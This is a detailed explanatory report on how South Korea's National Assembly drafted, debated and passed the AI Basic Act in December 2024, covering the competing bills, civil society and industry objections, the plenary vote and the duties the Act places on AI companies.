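# South Korea's National Assembly vote on the AI Basic Act, December 2024

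## How a law passes in South Korea, and the AI bills of 2020 to October 2024

On 26 December 2024 South Korea's National Assembly passed the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Establishment of Trust, or AI Basic Act, by 260 votes to 1 with 3 abstentions. The Ministry of Science and ICT's press release on the vote, *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), groups the Act's contents under three headings: national bodies to steer AI policy, support for the AI industry, and rules to build trust in generative AI and "high-impact" AI. High-impact AI is AI in listed fields that may seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights. The Act replaced 19 separate bills and passed more than four years after lawmakers began debating a framework law on AI.

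### The path of a bill

Korean laws take shape mostly in committee. The Ministry of Government Legislation's *2026년도 법제업무편람* (2026), the government's handbook on lawmaking, notes that members rarely object in the plenary, the sitting of the whole 300-seat Assembly, to a bill that a standing committee has approved. The steps are these:

1. At least ten members sign a bill, or the government submits one. The Speaker refers it to the standing committee responsible for the subject. AI bills go to the Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee (the science committee), which oversees the Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry).
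2. The committee waits at least 20 days before taking up a wholly new law, unless it votes that the matter is urgent. The sponsor then presents the bill, committee staff report on it and members debate it in general terms. A new law also needs a public hearing, though the committee can vote to skip it.
3. A subcommittee works on the text. It can propose amendments or draft a replacement.
4. The full committee votes. Where several bills cover the same subject, it usually writes one committee alternative (대안), drops the originals and puts the new text forward in the name of its chair.
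5. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee (the judiciary committee) checks the bill against the constitution and other statutes and corrects its wording. Since a 2021 amendment, the National Assembly Act has expressly barred it from going further than that.
6. The plenary votes. A majority of all members must attend, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. With all 300 seats filled, 151 members in the chamber and 76 votes are enough.
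7. The Speaker sends the bill to the government. The president has 15 days to promulgate it, which means publishing it officially as law, or to return it to the Assembly. The 15 days run from the transfer, not from the vote.

Each Assembly sits for four years, and any bill still pending when its term ends will lapse. Sponsors must reintroduce lapsed bills in the next Assembly and start over from the first step. Every AI framework bill in the 21st Assembly, which sat from 30 May 2020 to 29 May 2024, lapsed.

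### Which bill came first

Published accounts give different starting dates for the AI Basic Act because they refer to different bills. The earliest candidate is a bill to promote the AI industry that the independent lawmaker Kim Kyung-jin proposed in November 2019. It lapsed when the 20th Assembly ended. Park Cheol-eung of the newspaper Asia Economy reported that the National Human Rights Commission had responded to the bill by warning of discrimination and surveillance and asking lawmakers to write human rights protections into any such law.

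Accounts usually start on 13 July 2020, when Lee Sang-min tabled bill number 2101823 on AI research, industry promotion and ethical responsibility. Yang's 2025 study for the Korea Labor Institute, *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, treats it as the first of 13 framework bills in the 21st Assembly. The OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also counts from July 2020. Both sources can reasonably leave out Kim's bill, which was a promotion law from an earlier Assembly, whereas Lee's bill combined promotion with ethics, as the later bills did.

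The third date is December 2022, which Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill, 'Green Light'* (November 2024) gives for the AI Basic Act itself. This almost certainly refers to bill 18726 of 7 December 2022, on fostering the AI industry and building a foundation of trust, which appears in *인공지능 관련 주요 법안 발의현황 및 정책 동향* (2023), a survey of pending legislation by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim. None of the bills behind these dates is the one that passed in 2024. They all lapsed when their Assemblies ended, though wording and ideas from them survived.

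Attitudes to AI changed between 2020 and October 2024. Lee (2025), in *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations*, traces the early emphasis on competitiveness to a 2019 national AI strategy, which aimed to make the country the world's third most digitally competitive by 2030. In 2021, a chatbot called iLuda went offline within two weeks of its launch after making racist and discriminatory remarks. Its developer had trained it on people's private chat logs without their consent.

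### "Permit first, regulate later"

On 14 February 2023 the science committee's subcommittee on legislation passed a merged AI bill. Its best-known clause set out the principle of "permit first, regulate later". Shin & Kim explained that under the version in bill 18726, companies could research AI and launch AI services freely, and the state would regulate only if a problem arose. The authorities would therefore have to show that something had gone wrong, instead of the company having to show beforehand that its product was safe.

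The fullest account of this bill is in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), written for the digital rights group Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights, both of which campaigned against the bill. Chang, Lee and colleagues complain that the subcommittee acted suddenly, without adequate hearings, and that its minutes record no substantial debate on the main issues. They also say the science ministry was effectively directing the bill's content. The ministry answered the groups' objections in writing on 26 April 2023, and the groups sent back a rebuttal.

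Bill 18726 gave companies two duties for AI in high-risk fields, according to Shin & Kim: to notify people in advance and to take measures to make the system trustworthy. The merged text very probably kept something similar, since Jinbonet itself describes a 2024 bill with such duties as hardly different from it. Chang and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the merged text had no provisions for controlling AI risks or making businesses responsible for them. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), which supported their research, likewise found no obligations on providers. The better-founded complaint is that companies faced no consequences for ignoring these duties.

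The Human Rights Commission agreed with the critics about the main clause, "permit first, regulate later". According to Chang and colleagues, on 21 August 2023 it recommended to the Speaker that the Assembly delete the clause and add provisions against discrimination and human rights violations, including human rights impact assessments. The date and details depend on Jinbonet's account, but the advice is consistent with what the commission had told the previous Assembly about Kim's bill.

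The ministry then removed the clause. It presented the change as a response to civil society, but Jinbonet considered it a minimal concession that left companies' responsibilities as weak as before. According to Chang and colleagues, ministry officials told companies in closed meetings that they had "minimally incorporated civil society's opposing views". The ministry pressed for a vote before the AI summit that Seoul hosted in May 2024, and Asia Economy also reports talk of a late deal between the parties that month. The parties did not reach a deal, and the bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended on 29 May.

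### The 19 bills of the 22nd Assembly

New bills arrived as soon as the 22nd Assembly opened. Yang counts 21 in all, of which the science committee later merged 19. Another law firm note, Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), sorts the 19 by sponsor:

| Side | Bills | Lead sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| People Power Party (ruling) | 5 | Jung Jeom-sik, Ahn Cheol-soo, Kim Sung-won, Bae Jun-young, Jeong Hee-yong |
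| Opposition | 12 | Cho In-chul, Min Hyung-bae, Kwon Chil-seung, Han Min-soo, Hwang Hee, Lee Hoon-ki, Kim Woo-young, Lee Jeong-heon, Hwang Jung-a, Lee Hae-min, Chung Dong-young, Choi Min-hee |
| Joint | 2 | Cho Seung-lae, Lee In-seon |

Jung Jeom-sik's bill was the most important. Chang and colleagues report that every People Power Party member signed it, and they regard it as effectively the proposal of the government and the ruling party. The ministry had promised to drop "permit first, regulate later", and the bill left it out.

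On 31 October 2024, four civil society groups compared Jung's text with ten others in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024). The groups were Minbyun's digital information committee, the Institute for Digital Rights, Jinbonet and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. Two of them also produced the Jinbonet study, so the paper does not independently confirm that study's account. It is still a useful guide to the bills because it cites them by number and often by article.

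| Issue | Jung Jeom-sik's bill | Bills that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses of AI | None | Kwon Chil-seung: a ban with penalties, but the government would choose the banned types by decree |
| "Permit first, regulate later" | Absent | Kim Sung-won and Kim Woo-young: kept it |
| High-risk fields | Eight, including energy and water, health care, hiring and loans, and transport, plus any the government adds by decree | Hwang Hee: added prosecution and immigration control; Kwon: left the whole list to decree |
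| Rights of the people on the receiving end | None | Hwang Hee: rights to an explanation, to object or refuse, and to request records |
| Impact assessment | None | Lee Hoon-ki: a duty to "make efforts" to carry one out |
| Generative AI | Notices and labels, plus a safety duty | Five others: notices and labels only; Kim Woo-young: reporting duties for high-risk general-purpose models |

These differences cut across party lines. Kim Woo-young, from the opposition, kept the clause that the ministry had given up. Ahn Cheol-soo, from the ruling party, was one of only three sponsors to make non-discrimination a basic principle. Jung's bill was the only one of the 11 with a safety duty for generative AI, so the government's text was not the most permissive on every point. Yang divides the bills into those that leaned towards promoting industry, those that leaned towards protecting rights and those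 that mixed the two. Both parties have members in the first two groups, and Jung's bill is in the third. The Assembly was arguing about how much regulation to add to a promotion law, which was easier to settle than a contest between two parties' programmes would have been.

### The hearing and the arguments on each side

The science committee held its public hearing on 24 September 2024. Asia Economy confirms the date in the caption to a photo of Science Vice Minister Kang Do-hyun answering questions at the session, which also covered bills on digital inclusion. The four groups counted only 11 AI bills pending five weeks later, which would mean that sponsors introduced the other eight after the hearing.

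Kang had already given the ministry's view to the committee on 3 September. According to the minutes that Yang cites, Kang said that promotion and regulation were hard to settle in one go, and that the EU's AI Act listed cases and was difficult to enforce. Kang also said that AI touched so many fields that ministries had to keep their rules consistent. Earlier in the same meeting, Lee Hae-min, an opposition member and sponsor of one of the 19 bills, had argued that the European and American models were converging and that Korea should find a balance between them.

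Competition was one of the three main arguments that supporters made for a quick vote. In 2023 Shin & Kim summarised the government's view that the United States and China were ahead, and that a law built around regulation could put the country's "AI sovereignty" at risk. This concern about competition extended well beyond the ministry. Even the stated reasons for a rival bill on AI liability from February 2023, translated in Digital Policy Alert's *Korea* (2023), open with AI as a matter of "national survival" and with the race among the EU, the United States and China to invest.

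Another was legal certainty. Shin & Kim expected a framework law to remove companies' doubt about which rules would apply when they decide whether to invest in an AI product. But the firm also pointed out that the text left the scope of high-impact AI and the detailed criteria to an enforcement decree, the presidential order that implements a statute. Even after a quick vote, companies might have to wait a long time to learn what the rules required.

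The third was Europe's example. The EU reached political agreement on its AI Act in December 2023 and adopted it in June 2024, and Asia Economy says the European law gave the Korean bill momentum. Both sides could cite the EU law, which made a Korean law look overdue but also banned some uses of AI outright, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. Of the 11 Korean bills the groups compared, only Kwon's contained a ban of any kind.

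The groups agreed that Korea needed a law on AI but disputed the urgency. They argued that the state could promote AI without a new statute. A law on digital policy already allowed the state to support AI, the science ministry had budgeted about 900 billion won for AI and digital innovation in 2025, and a presidential AI committee had begun work on 26 September, before the Assembly passed a law. This is a strong point against the competition argument, because Korea lacked protections against harm from AI, and most of the bills offered few.

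Their detailed criticism concerned who would answer to whom. Most of the bills placed duties on "AI business operators" and offered some protection to "users". The groups asked which of these a hospital would be if it bought a diagnostic system from a developer and used it on patients. They asked the same about someone whose welfare claim an agency decides with AI: that person uses nothing, may never learn that AI was involved, and could fall outside the law altogether. They wanted the law to name such people and give them rights to an explanation, to object and to complain to an authority. (The Act's later term is "affected persons".)

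The groups also wanted penalties. None of the 11 bills included penalties for companies that neglected their duties towards high-risk AI, and three only allowed the minister to recommend compliance. The ministry answered that penalties first needed social consensus. The groups asked in reply whether the rest of the law did not need it too. They also argued that the early stage of the technology was a reason to enact bans, since companies would fight any prohibition on products they had already built.

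Not all of their evidence supports the rules they asked for. They cited KB Kookmin Bank, which they say dismissed 240 call-centre staff in December 2023 after introducing an AI service. They also cited an industrial robot that crushed a worker to death in November 2023 after mistaking the person for a box. Impact assessments and a right to an explanation would do little about redundancies, and the robot's failure looks like a matter for workplace safety law as much as for an AI statute. The welfare claimant is the better example because that case concerns a gap in the bills.

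The groups also objected to the regulator. All 11 bills assumed that the science ministry would administer the law, and the groups doubted that a ministry devoted to building up the industry would police it. They asked for an independent authority to enforce the rules. They also asked for a special Assembly committee to review the bills across the standing committees' jurisdictions, but the bills stayed with the science committee.

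## Committee review and the disputes over the text, November to December 2024

On 13 November 2024 the policy chiefs of the ruling and opposition parties agreed on an AI Basic Act, and the science committee finished its work on the AI bills within two weeks. Its subcommittee on legislation approved a text merging the 19 bills on 21 November, and the full committee adopted it as the committee alternative on 26 November. Both parties also wanted to repeal a law on mobile phone subsidies, and the repeal moved together with the AI bill. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill*, ruling-party members objected to one measure in the package, which concerned phones rather than AI.

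The vote on 26 November was unanimous, according to the law firm Yulchon's note *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and Yoo's same-day report for the regulatory news service MLex, *South Korea's basic law on AI moves closer to final approval* (2024). Merging so many bills probably helped, because sponsors on both sides could claim the result as their own. On 25 November, Cho In-chul, an opposition member from Gwangju, said that the text included key provisions of Cho's bill and gave Gwangju a legal foundation as an "AI hub" (Asia Business Daily, *Joincheol Jo*).

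### How the calendar slipped

Forecasts of the plenary vote changed at almost every stage:

| Date in 2024 | Event | Plenary vote then expected |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November | Subcommittee approves the merged text | Before the end of the year |
| 26 November | Science committee adopts the committee alternative | As early as 28 November |
| 3 December | President Yoon declares martial law late in the evening | 10 December |
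| 17 December | Judiciary committee approves the bill | 30 December |

Martial law explains only part of the delay. Asia Business Daily's *Science and ICT Committee Approves AI Basic Act* gave the first firm date, which left the judiciary committee two days for its review and had already passed when Yoon declared martial law. On 3 December, the day of the declaration, Park Sung-kyu of the news site My Daily reported that the judiciary committee would take up the bill on 9 December and the plenary on 10 December. The Assembly instead spent the next days on the crisis and impeached Yoon on 14 December. The judiciary committee approved the bill on 17 December, eight days later than planned.

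The crisis delayed the bill, but the parties still agreed on it. Oh Byoung-il, the president of Jinbonet, writes for APC that they passed it in the name of "cooperation for people's livelihood". The two parties were in open conflict over the presidency, and the bill was one of the few things they could still do together because they had already settled on it.

### Two subcommittee meetings

On 25 November, Asia Business Daily reported remarks within the science committee that nobody had expected the subcommittee to approve the bill straight away. Chang and colleagues count only two subcommittee meetings on the bill. People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and other groups argued that one or two reviews could hardly produce a sound new statute.

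The committee had not disclosed the details of the bill when MLex reported the vote on 26 November, and MLex understood that the law would leave out high-performance foundation models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The text in fact included a safety duty for systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation, to be set in the enforcement decree.

The subject was not new to the Assembly, and Chang and colleagues themselves consider the text not much different from the merged bill of 2023, which weakens the complaint about haste. The complaint is much stronger for the parts that appeared only in November, above all the exemption for defence and national security and the ministry's power to investigate companies, because members had no earlier debate on these to draw on.

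### Banned uses of AI

The committee alternative did not ban any use of AI. Asia Business Daily attributes this to industry's concern about excessive regulation. According to Chang and colleagues, the government's reasons were that no jurisdiction outside the European Union had such bans and that they could hold back the industry. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations* reports that participants at a science ministry meeting in April 2024 had said Korea needed a different framework from the EU's because, unlike the EU, it had its own AI industry. The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024) reports that Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG's AI research institute, also asked for no more than minimal standards when he spoke as an expert at the science committee's September hearing.

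Civil society groups wanted a list in the statute. The four groups' October paper pointed to practices that the EU bans or restricts:

- social credit scoring
- databases of faces collected from the internet, such as the one built by the American company Clearview AI
- real-time biometric identification at a distance
- predictive policing.

The groups asked whether leaving these out meant that Korea intended to allow them. They also argued that a state hurts its own industry by letting companies develop products it may later prohibit.

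The government's first reason is weak because it shows only that Korea would have been early, and the government, as Oh notes, celebrated having the world's second AI law. The second reason has some force against a broad or vague ban, but much less against a short list like this one, where the likely customers are mostly public bodies. Oh cites CCTV that the Korean police had reportedly finished developing and testing, which was meant to identify and track people and to predict crime and behaviour. A ban on the European model might have restricted the police more than it restricted any Korean exporter.

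Kwon Chil-seung's bill, the only one with a ban, would not have given the groups what they wanted. It left the banned uses to a decree and put broad exceptions in the statute. The groups preferred the European method, in which each prohibition has its own narrow exceptions.

### Defence and national security

Article 4(2) of the committee alternative exempted AI developed or used for defence or national security, with the enforcement decree to define which systems qualified. In October the four groups had instead asked for the law to treat AI for espionage, counter-espionage and weapons as high-risk, and had listed it among the uses that the EU's AI Act and a United States executive order treated as dangerous. They were wrong about the EU law, which exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and so gave supporters of the Korean exemption a precedent.

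The clause had become much more sensitive by the time the judiciary committee met on 17 December. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* recounts an exchange between Kim Yong-min of the main opposition Democratic Party and the science minister, Yoo Sang-im. Kim objected to the use of a decree, saying, "Defining it by Presidential Decree means broadly excluding everything." Citing the alleged tracking of lawmakers' locations during martial law two weeks earlier, Kim asked whether exempt AI could be used for the same purpose and whether anyone had considered safeguards. Kim also suggested classing defence AI as high-impact, much as the groups had proposed.

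Yoo replied that the AI Basic Act should go ahead as a framework law and that separate legislation could deal with defence if necessary. When Kim pressed the point about high-impact AI, Yoo gave the same answer.

This left a gap, since nothing obliged anyone to write the second law. Chang and colleagues proposed doing it the other way round: cover defence and security AI now, and let a special law replace those rules later if the armed forces needed different ones. That would have met the minister's concern about specialised rules without leaving the field empty in the meantime. (The promised legislation comes up again in the account of the Act's later history.)

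Kim's example supports this argument less than it appears to, because the bill's duties for high-impact AI mainly covered notices, risk management and documentation. Even without the exemption, they would not have prohibited anyone from tracking a lawmaker. Preventing that would have required a ban on certain kinds of surveillance, and the subcommittee had already decided against bans.

Chang and colleagues state that the exemption was added at the request of the National Intelligence Service, South Korea's spy agency. They cite no document or minutes, and Asia Business Daily's account of the debate does not mention the agency. The claim is plausible because the exemption was in the agency's interest and was added late, but its only source is a group that campaigned against the exemption.

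### Lists of training data

Two ministries also disagreed publicly in the judiciary committee. Jeong Hyang-mi, who headed the copyright bureau at the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism, asked members to add a paragraph to the bill's transparency article that would have required companies to disclose a list of the data used to train generative AI. Jeong limited the request to a list, and only for AI connected with creative work.

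Kim Hyun, another Democratic Party member, called this unacceptable and argued that a new paragraph was unnecessary because the bill already let special provisions in other laws take precedence. Yoo said that Han Duck-soo, the prime minister and by then acting president, had settled the matter that morning, and that the culture ministry official seemed to have bypassed the proper hierarchy.

Neither reply addressed the problem the four groups had pointed out in October, that people cannot find out they have a claim unless companies publish an outline of their training data and explain how they handle copyright and personal information. Deferring to other laws helps a writer or musician only if another law requires disclosure, and Korean copyright law did not. Yoo's answer concerned which official could speak for the government.

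At least two of the bills included provisions on disclosing information about training data. Under Jung Jeom-sik's bill, the one closest to the government, companies with high-risk AI were to prepare ways to explain an overview of their training data, as far as technically possible. Kim Woo-young's bill included training data in its reporting duties for high-risk general-purpose models.

Jeong's case was stronger on the merits than on procedure, because a new disclosure duty was a matter of policy and so outside the judiciary committee's remit. The time to raise it was November, before the science committee voted. The idea returned on 13 June 2025 in a member's bill that would require AI businesses to "make efforts" at disclosure, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Partial amendment to Basic Act on Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*.

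### The power to investigate

Article 40 of the committee alternative allowed the science ministry to investigate when it found or suspected a violation, or when someone reported one. Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party told the judiciary committee that the original bills did not contain this power, and that adding new content while merging bills was a bad way to legislate. In November, an anonymous aide to a science committee member had complained to Asia Business Daily that the state could now "arbitrarily investigate companies whenever it wants". The aide said there had been "no discussion" of the power and that it contradicted the purpose of a law meant to promote the industry.

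Park was probably right about where the clause came from. In the 11 bills that the four groups compared, the strongest general tool for enforcing companies' duties was a recommendation from the minister. Hwang Hee's bill went a little further on one point by letting users ask for an order to release records that a company had refused to show them. Chang and colleagues also describe the investigative power as new. The comparison does not cover the other eight bills, so it is not conclusive.

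The aide exaggerates the power, since the ministry needed at least a suspicion or a complaint to use it, although suspicion is a low bar. The objection also overlooks that without Article 40, companies' duties towards high-impact AI would have been close to voluntary. A company that neglected them faced a fine only if it then disobeyed a corrective order, and the ministry could not properly issue an order without first establishing the facts. Jinbonet counts the power among the improvements on Jung's bill, even though it distrusted the ministry that would use it.

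### Civil society's own bill

The groups got some of what they had asked for in October. Most of the bills had defined AI as the electronic realisation of human abilities such as learning and reasoning, which the groups thought broad enough to include old-fashioned translation software. The committee alternative used the OECD's definition, as the groups had recommended. It also defined "affected persons" and added the assessment of school pupils to the high-impact fields. It is hard to tell how far the groups' lobbying caused these changes, because some members had included similar ideas in their own bills.

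The groups were not satisfied, and had drafted their own AI framework act to prevent harm from AI and set up procedures for people to seek a remedy when it occurred. They could not get it introduced as a bill, so on 3 December, a week after the committee vote and the day martial law was declared, they submitted it as a legislative petition through a single member, Kim Nam-geun of the Democratic Party. Chang and colleagues describe the petition as a stepping stone for improving the AI Basic Act later, so the groups no longer expected to change the text before the plenary vote.

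Oh goes further, writing that no lawmaker fought to protect citizens' safety and rights. This claim is unfair to Kim Nam-geun and to Kim Yong-min, who challenged the defence exemption in committee, but it is accurate about the votes, since the science committee had approved the bill without dissent.

### Industry's complaints

Companies had kept bans out of the bill but still objected to it. My Daily reported their objections on 3 December. The main one was that "high-impact AI" was too vague for a company to tell whether its service fell under the rules. One industry source wanted the law to give concrete criteria, such as the type and size of a model. Companies also feared that regulators would class AI in self-driving cars and medical devices as high-impact, which would require them to plan for risks and keep records.

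These are two different complaints. Most of the 11 bills had named medical devices and transport, so makers of those products had little reason to be uncertain. Their real objection was to the duties. The complaint about vagueness was fairer for services outside the obvious fields, and companies and their critics agreed on it. Chang and colleagues could not tell from the final text whether AI for recognising emotions or influencing elections counted as high-impact. Both sides would have benefited from a more precise statute, though they would have disagreed about its contents.

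Companies also objected to the cost of labelling AI-generated output, since new labelling technology would burden small firms most. The bill did not specify where a label should go or what form it should take. A source in the content industry said mandatory watermarks could also restrict artistic freedom. Overlapping regulation was another worry, because the Korea Communications Commission, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, was planning a separate law to protect AI users. A company might have to comply with existing laws, the AI Basic Act and the commission's rules at the same time.

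After the judiciary committee approved the bill, companies sounded more relaxed. In Asia Business Daily's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'*, Kim Dong-hwan, chief executive of the AI start-up FortyTwoMaru, supported quick passage and wanted a detailed discussion of copyright and the use of training data afterwards. Another industry source said there was little disagreement because the bill contained "only basic content", but companies would react badly if the follow-up policies turned into regulation.

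## The plenary vote of 26 December 2024 and the law it adopted

The plenary passed the committee alternative on the afternoon of Thursday 26 December 2024. Of the 264 members present, 260 voted in favour, one voted against and three abstained, according to Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*. The article does not name the four who withheld support and mentions no speeches on the bill. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), by a law professor at Seoul National University, cites the official minutes of the sitting but does not name the four either. Neither source gives their reasons, so it is unclear whether they thought the bill too weak or too strict.

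The vote total implies that at least 68 members of the ruling People Power Party, or 63%, voted in favour. By the usual count, the party held 108 of the 300 seats, and the other parties and independents held 192. Even if all 192 voted in favour, the remaining 68 votes must have come from the People Power Party. Each absence or abstention among the 192 raises that minimum.

Attendance at another vote that day also suggests that People Power Party members supported the bill. Only 195 members voted on nominees to the Constitutional Court, because most of the party stayed out. At least 69 of the members present for the AI bill therefore did not vote on the nominees, and at least 65 of those 69 voted for the bill.

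Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, told Andrews in a January 2025 interview in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation* that all parties supported the law. The two large ones certainly did. The figures don't show whether the smallest parties did, since all the dissent could have come from a group of three or four members.

Members with doubts also had a reason to vote yes. At the judiciary committee on 17 December, the chair had said that the Assembly should pass the bill first and fix any unfinished parts by amendment, according to minutes that Park quotes.

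### The other votes that day

The Assembly had impeached Yoon on 14 December. On 27 December, the day after the AI vote, it also impeached the acting president, Han Duck-soo, despite what Associated Press' *South Korea's opposition-controlled parliament votes to impeach acting president* (2024) calls "vehement protests" from the governing party.

The immediate dispute was over the Constitutional Court, which had to decide whether to remove Yoon from office. Removal required six votes, and only six of the nine seats were filled, so a single justice could have kept Yoon in power. On 26 December the Assembly voted to fill the three vacancies. Xinhua's *S. Korea's parliament votes for appointment of 3 constitutional court justices* (2024) reports that Han had said in an address earlier that day that the parties would have to agree before any appointment. The Democratic Party responded with the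 motion to impeach Han.

The figures for the nominees come from Kim (2024), in *National Assembly votes to appoint Constitutional Court justice nominees*:

| Vote on 26 December | Present | For | Against | Abstained | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Basic Act | 264 | 260 | 1 | 3 | – |
| Ma Eun-hyuk (Democratic Party nominee) | 195 | 193 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Jeong Gye-seon (Democratic Party nominee) | 195 | 193 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
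| Cho Han-chang (People Power Party nominee) | 195 | 185 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Most People Power Party members refused to vote even on Cho, whom their own party had recommended in a letter to the Speaker on 9 December, according to the legal newspaper 한국법률일보. They argued that an acting president had no authority to appoint justices. This objection did not apply to ordinary legislation, so the same members could vote for the AI bill that day.

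The Assembly also repealed the handset subsidy law, ten years after its introduction. Another bill reclassified AI digital textbooks from official textbooks to "educational materials", which school principals can choose whether to use. Asia Business Daily gives no vote margins for either bill. A proposal to double the limit on protected bank deposits to 100 million won did not reach the plenary.

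The textbook bill raised different questions from the AI Basic Act, which was meant to promote AI. The education ministry planned to start the textbook programme in 2025. Chang and colleagues describe strong opposition from teachers and parents, who worried about the use of pupils' data, the cost to local education offices and whether the books worked. The AI Basic Act, by contrast, did not oblige anyone to buy or use an AI product.

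### The plan, the committee and support for industry

The Korea Legislation Research Institute's English version of the Act (2025) has 43 articles. Thirteen, Articles 13 to 25, concern support for technology and industry. Six, Articles 31 to 36, contain the main duties of AI business operators.

Article 6 requires the science minister to draw up a national AI plan every three years. The plan sets policy direction and covers specialist training and measures to build trust in AI. The National AI Committee, which Articles 7 and 8 place under the president, must first approve it. Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024) notes that the president chairs the committee and that most of its members come from the private sector.

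The Act gave the existing committee a legal basis and a role in regulation. The committee deliberates on policy for high-impact AI and can add to the measures that companies must take under Article 34. Because most of its members come from the private sector, it is open to much the same objection that civil society groups had raised against the science ministry as regulator.

Article 12 allows the minister to run an AI Safety Institute, which the Ministry of Science and ICT describes as a specialised body to protect people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks. Article 11 allows the minister to designate a separate centre for AI policy and international norms.

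The industry articles cover research funding, technical standards, help with adopting AI, support for small firms and start-ups, recruitment of specialists and expansion abroad. Under Article 15, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, the government is to fund projects that produce training data and set up a system to supply it to companies. Article 25 allows administrative and financial support for AI data centres. Article 23 provides for regional AI clusters, and Cho In-chul was presumably referring to it when claiming a legal foundation for Gwangju as an "AI hub".

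Much of this is permissive. The government "may" support research and help build data centres, so how much these articles help industry depends on later budgets. The duties on companies are mostly worded with "shall".

### Which AI counts as high-impact

The Act contains two definitions of AI. It keeps the broad one that civil society groups disliked and adds a definition of an "AI system" that follows the OECD. The addition matters because only an AI system in a listed field can count as high-impact. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation of the original text, gives these fields:

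- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- the provision of health care
- medical devices, including digital ones
- nuclear materials and facilities
- analysis of biometric information, such as faces and fingerprints, for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgments or evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
- the operation of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems
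- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as whether someone qualifies for a service or has to pay for it
- assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary education
- any other field that the enforcement decree adds because of a significant impact on life, safety or basic rights.

The list covers the welfare claimant whom the groups had worried about in October, at least if a public body uses AI to decide the claim. It could also cover an AI textbook that assesses pupils. The biometric item covers only criminal investigations and arrests, so face recognition in a shop falls outside it. Chang and colleagues also doubt whether the list includes AI that courts use to reach judgments. The item on public bodies might cover such AI, but its examples concern administration.

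### What companies have to do

The duties apply to companies abroad as well if their activities affect the Korean market or users in Korea. AI for defence or national security is exempt, and the Act bans no use of AI. The consequences of a breach vary a good deal from article to article:

| Article | Duty | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 31(1) | Tell users in advance that a product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI | A fine, with no corrective order needed first |
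| 31(2) and (3) | Label the output of generative AI, and make clear to users when realistic sound, images or video come from AI | Investigation and corrective order, then a fine if the company disobeys |
| 32 | For systems above a threshold of training computation: manage risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the minister | As above |
| 33 | Check in advance whether the AI is high-impact | No fine of its own |
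| 34 | For high-impact AI: manage risks, prepare explanations, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records | Investigation and corrective order, then a fine if the company disobeys |
| 35 | For high-impact AI: make an effort to assess the effect on basic rights beforehand | No fine of its own |
| 36 | For foreign companies above certain thresholds: appoint a representative in Korea | A fine, with no corrective order needed first |

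The maximum fine under Article 43 is 30 million won, or about US$20,000. It is the same for a start-up and a multinational, whereas the largest EU fines rise with worldwide turnover. A large company could easily afford it. The corrective order under Article 40 is probably a stronger sanction, because the minister can order a company to stop the violation, which could mean withdrawing a product until it is fixed.

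Chang and colleagues write that companies with high-impact AI face fines only for disobeying an order. That is correct for the measures in Article 34, but both Shin & Kim and the Future of Privacy Forum list failure to give advance notice as a separate ground for a fine. The Act therefore punishes a missing notice more directly than a missing risk plan, possibly because a missing notice is easy to prove, while an inspector has to judge whether a risk plan is good enough.

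Article 34 also gives companies leeway in how they comply. They "shall" take the measures, but the minister sets out the details in a public notice and can only recommend that companies follow them. Companies can instead satisfy the article with equivalent measures of their own. In an investigation, a company could therefore admit that it had ignored the ministry's detailed guidance and still argue that it had complied with the law.

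The labelling rules are partly redundant. Article 31(2) covers all output of generative AI, and Article 31(3) covers output that people could mistake for the real thing. Park blames a drafting error for the overlap. Only Article 31(3), however, lets artists and film-makers place the label where it will not spoil the work.

Seth Hays, a consultant whom Andrews quotes, connects the labelling rules with a seven-month crackdown on sexually explicit deepfakes then under way. The Act does little about the people who make them, because its duties fall on businesses. Park points out that ordinary users have no duties under the Act, though Park believes they produce most deepfakes. Labels that the software adds automatically would still mark some deepfakes, at least until someone removed the labels.

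Article 32 left its computation threshold to the enforcement decree, so no developer could tell on the day of the vote whether the article would apply to its models.

### A company that sells a hiring tool

Suppose a Korean company develops AI that scores job applications, and an employer buys it to decide whom to interview. Before the sale, the developer has to do the following:

1. Check whether the tool is high-impact AI (Article 33). The Act names hiring as an example, so it almost certainly is. If in doubt, the developer can ask the ministry to confirm.
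2. Tell users in advance that the product runs on high-impact AI (Article 31).
3. Draw up and operate a plan to manage risks and another to protect users. Arrange for people to oversee the system, and keep documents that show all this (Article 34).
4. Prepare to explain the tool's results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, its training data, as far as this is technically possible (Article 34).
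5. Make an effort to assess beforehand how the tool could affect people's basic rights (Article 35).

The last step is voluntary in practice, but it could help the company sell the tool to the government, because Article 35 directs public bodies to give priority to high-impact products that have undergone an assessment. A firm that sells only to private employers has no such incentive.

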